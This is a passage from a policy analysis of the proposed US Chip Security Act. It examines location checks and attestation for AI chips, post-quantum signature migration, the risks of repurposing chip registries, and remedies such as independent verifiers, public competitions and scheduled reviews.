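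Existing standards have gaps that someone will have to fill. The programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) describes a talk on Nvidia's attestation that covered inconsistent implementations across the industry, missing standards for attestation policy, and the open problem of how to prove that dozens of chips in a rack belong together. If other companies copied Nvidia's solutions, these could become the standard before any committee had discussed them.

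Replacing the software would mean retraining auditors and rewriting contracts and reports, which could take several years. Nvidia would gain from the delay because it collects anonymous data on faults from across the service and plans to use that data to predict failures. A rival with few users would have less data and could make worse predictions, so each new customer would add to Nvidia's lead, much as in Arthur's model.

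#### Signature algorithms

Nvidia's H100 signs its attestations with elliptic-curve cryptography. This and RSA are the two most common families of signature algorithms, and a large enough quantum computer could work out the private keys of both from the public ones. Nobody is known to have built such a computer, but in 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published replacements for these algorithms. It also proposed that US agencies stop using the older ones by 2035, when a chip sold in 2030 could still be running.

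Quantum computers pose a limited danger to location checks. A forged reply is only useful while the verifier is waiting for it, so a quantum computer in 2040 could not fake a check from 2028. Stored records of training runs are more vulnerable, because a government could later forge a record and claim it was old. An attacker could also sign malicious firmware for any chip that still relied on the old signature algorithm.

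Signature size is a practical obstacle to changing algorithms. A typical H100 signature takes up 96 bytes, while one common setting of NIST's main replacement needs 3,309. A specification with a fixed 96-byte field would have to change, as would any chip whose root of trust could handle only the older algorithm. Chipmakers benefit a little from postponing the redesign. The problem is already well known, so this mistake would be hard to excuse.

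#### Silicon or firmware

A feature fixed in silicon stays until the owner replaces the chip. In 2019 a security researcher disclosed a flaw in the permanent start-up code of several generations of iPhone. Apple could correct the code in new phones, but not in the hundreds of millions already sold. A similar flaw in an AI chip could last for the five or six years that a data centre normally keeps the chip.

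Firmware is easier to repair than silicon, but the company that can repair it can also add new functions. An importing country might therefore want the most sensitive limits built into silicon, such as a rule that landmark servers can only ask for a signed reply. The chip maker would rather put everything in firmware. A reasonable compromise is to put as little as possible in silicon and test that part the most.

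The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which criticised the May 2025 version of the Chip Security Act, also warns that old chips could keep their vulnerabilities after the legal requirements change. Companies and governments already struggle to secure products that their makers no longer support.

#### The legal definition of a covered chip

Chipmakers design products around the limits in export rules. In October 2022 BIS restricted chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the resulting A800 and H800 in China. BIS changed its definition of restricted chips a year later, but by then Chinese companies had bought large numbers of the two models. Even if regulators correct a bad definition quickly, its effects last as long as the chips sold under it.

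The June text covers several existing export-control categories and any "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" items. It excludes products not designed or marketed for data centres, so a company could gain by selling a powerful card as a workstation product. The Commerce Department would have to update the definition "routinely", but the stated purpose of the updates is to keep the requirements limited to data-centre products. The text is less clear about how the department should respond if smugglers fill data centres with workstation cards.

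#### Reuse for surveillance or shutdown

A location system has to identify each chip, record who should have it and contact it regularly. A government would need the same capabilities to license the use of chips. O'Gara and colleagues discuss location checks alongside offline licensing, in which a chip needs a valid licence to keep working at full capacity. In one version, the chip can do a fixed amount of work before its owner has to renew the licence.

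Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans to propose a bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae. Nvidia's software can currently only observe chips, so the company could not use it to switch off smuggled ones in China, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out.

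Supporters of the Act deny that it could lead to shutdowns. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the Act does not direct the department to require them.

Once several agencies have copies of a chip registry, nobody can be sure that every copy has been erased, and investigators who rely on it will want to keep it. Reusing a system for a new purpose can be legitimate, as when researchers used a system for preventing ship collisions to find illegal fishing. But reuse is a problem if governments accepted a limited check on the promise that it would stay limited.

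### Remedies and what they cost

#### Performance requirements

A performance requirement would let companies replace a timing method with a better one without waiting for a new law, but it would also be vague. A chipmaker might take "reliable verification" to mean 90% accuracy while a regulator takes it to mean 99.9%, and a company that can choose between interpretations will tend to choose the one that costs less.

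Numerical requirements help, but they need to cover both false alarms and missed cheating. If a monthly check wrongly flagged 1% of one million chips, BIS would have 10,000 false alarms to investigate every month. A rule could set a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum detection rate in trials where people try to cheat, though somebody would have to pay for those trials. Two methods that both passed might still be incompatible, so the rule would also need a common format for results.

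#### Replaceable algorithms

Engineers can design a system so that each message identifies the algorithm it uses and verifiers can accept more than one algorithm. Chips could also be made with two keys, one for today's algorithms and one for a quantum-resistant replacement.

The web's encryption protocol allowed a choice of algorithms, and the obsolete ones stayed available, which made the FREAK and Logjam attacks possible. A list of permitted algorithms therefore needs a removal date for each entry, after which verifiers reject it. Older chips that can't use the replacement would then start to fail their checks, but BIS could require on-site audits for those chips until their owners retire them.

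#### Several independent verifiers

With three landmark operators, a rule could accept any result that two of them confirmed. If each operator were independently unavailable 1% of the time, fewer than two would be available about 0.03% of the time. One operator could drop out or lose its certification without stopping the system, and no operator could falsify a result alone.

Three networks would cost roughly three times as much as one, or $7.5 million to $37.5 million a year based on Avellar and Grunewald's estimate for the landmarks. More organisations would also see the data. The operators would be less independent than they looked if all three relied on the same chipmaker's certificates, so this remedy works best with a second certificate from another body.

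For shutdowns, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would make abuse harder but would also slow the response to a real violation.

#### Open reference designs

A public design lets AMD or a small chipmaker build a compatible check without copying Nvidia's product. It also lets foreign governments look for backdoors. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers still have to develop thoroughly vetted, open-source hardware for secure start-up and tamper-proofing. Chipmakers would then have to adopt it.

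Publishing a design doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it, so somebody has to pay for regular reviews. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the open-source encryption library OpenSSL, had been there for about two years when researchers discovered it in 2014, and it affected around 17% of websites with trusted certificates. If every AI chip used the same design, one flaw could affect them all, so it helps to have at least two separate implementations.

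#### Public competitions

The best model for choosing a common design is the competition that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The US government's previous standard, from 1977, had keys that were becoming too short. Many cryptographers also distrusted it because the NSA had helped design it in secret. In January 1997, NIST announced that it would choose the replacement in public. Entrants had to publish their designs and agree to give up royalties if they won.

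NIST accepted 15 candidates, and researchers spent the next two years attacking them. The competitors had a strong incentive to find flaws in one another's work. NIST named five finalists in 1999, chose the design by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen in October 2000, and published the standard in November 2001. Even a successful standard takes time to replace the old one, and NIST let agencies encrypt data with a strengthened version of the old cipher until the end of 2023.

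NIST's later competition for quantum-resistant algorithms shows why the long public phase is worthwhile. A candidate called SIKE had survived five years of scrutiny and several rounds of the competition when two researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a single processor core.

A competition for location checks could be shorter, since entries would mostly combine known techniques, but it would still take perhaps two years. CSET notes that nobody knows exactly how many chips smugglers divert. If they diverted 100,000 a year, and a working check would have stopped a tenth of them, a two-year delay would let another 20,000 through. BIS could reduce that number by requiring audits in the meantime.

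CSET proposes something similar. Each company would begin with its preferred method, and after a testing period BIS could require the best one or keep the choice open. The testing period is a good idea, but BIS would learn much more from it if outsiders could attack every method and publish what they found. Otherwise, a method may win simply because it has the most users when the period ends.

#### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

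If a rule expires, its supporters have to make the case for it again. But chipmakers may hesitate to invest in a check that could disappear, and smugglers may wait for it to lapse. Renewal can also become routine. Congress set the surveillance powers in section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, then renewed them repeatedly until they lapsed in 2020.

A safer rule would let approval of a method expire but keep the duty to verify in force. For example, BIS could approve a timing method for five years and renew the approval only after a new trial. Companies would know how long they could rely on their investment, and enforcement would not lapse if officials missed a deadline.

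Scheduled reviews are less disruptive, but officials can hold one and change nothing. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, yet the international text for the Trusted Platform Module stayed the same for more than a decade while the industry version was revised. Reviews also give lobbyists regular opportunities to weaken a rule. Reviews are more useful if the agency has to publish its evidence and explain any decision to keep a method that researchers have broken.

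### How does the Chip Security Act measure up?

The final wording had not been published as of 4 December 2026, but Eastland reports only minimal changes, so the June text is a reasonable guide to the Act's structure. The table compares that text with the remedies.

| Remedy | What the June text provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Performance requirements | A choice of audits, company statements, timing checks or other approved mechanisms | A number for "significant confidence" |
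| Replaceable algorithms | Nothing specific | Removal dates for old algorithms |
| Independent verifiers | Room for several operators | A requirement to have more than one |
| Open designs and competitions | Public consultation and support for research | Public trials in which outsiders try to cheat |
| Expiry dates | None | Any end date for the duty or for approved methods |
| Scheduled reviews | Four, between two and five years after enactment | Any review after the fifth year |

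The reviews are the strongest part. The Commerce Department would have to look for new vulnerabilities and estimate the cost of defeating each method at scale. If it found that a smuggler could defeat a check on 1,000 chips for $50,000, it would know that the check deterred almost nobody.

But the reviews would cover possible "enhancements" to the existing mechanisms, without explicitly covering whether to remove one that had failed or collected too much information. Requirements therefore seem more likely to grow than to shrink. Any enhanced mechanism would apply when a company exported, re-exported or transferred a chip, so a chip that stayed with the same owner in Malaysia could keep its original check for the rest of its working life.

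If the president signed the Act in December 2026, the last review would be due in December 2031, but the department would have to assess the competitiveness of foreign chips every year, with no end date. Chips sold in 2031 might still be in use in 2037, after NIST's proposed deadline for abandoning the older signature algorithms.

The waiver would be a poor remedy for technical lock-in. The department could use it only if the mechanisms burdened American competitiveness, conflicted with national security, and left a problem with foreign chips that the department's other powers had not solved. If researchers broke the timing check in 2029 while American chips were still far ahead, the department could not easily meet those conditions.

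The department would have a better option, because the Act defines a chip security mechanism so broadly. It could amend its own regulations to require audits while engineers repaired the timing check. That would be much harder if the regulations had made a single tool compulsory or if BIS no longer had enough trained auditors. The department could prepare by continuing some audits everywhere, including at data centres that pass every timing check.
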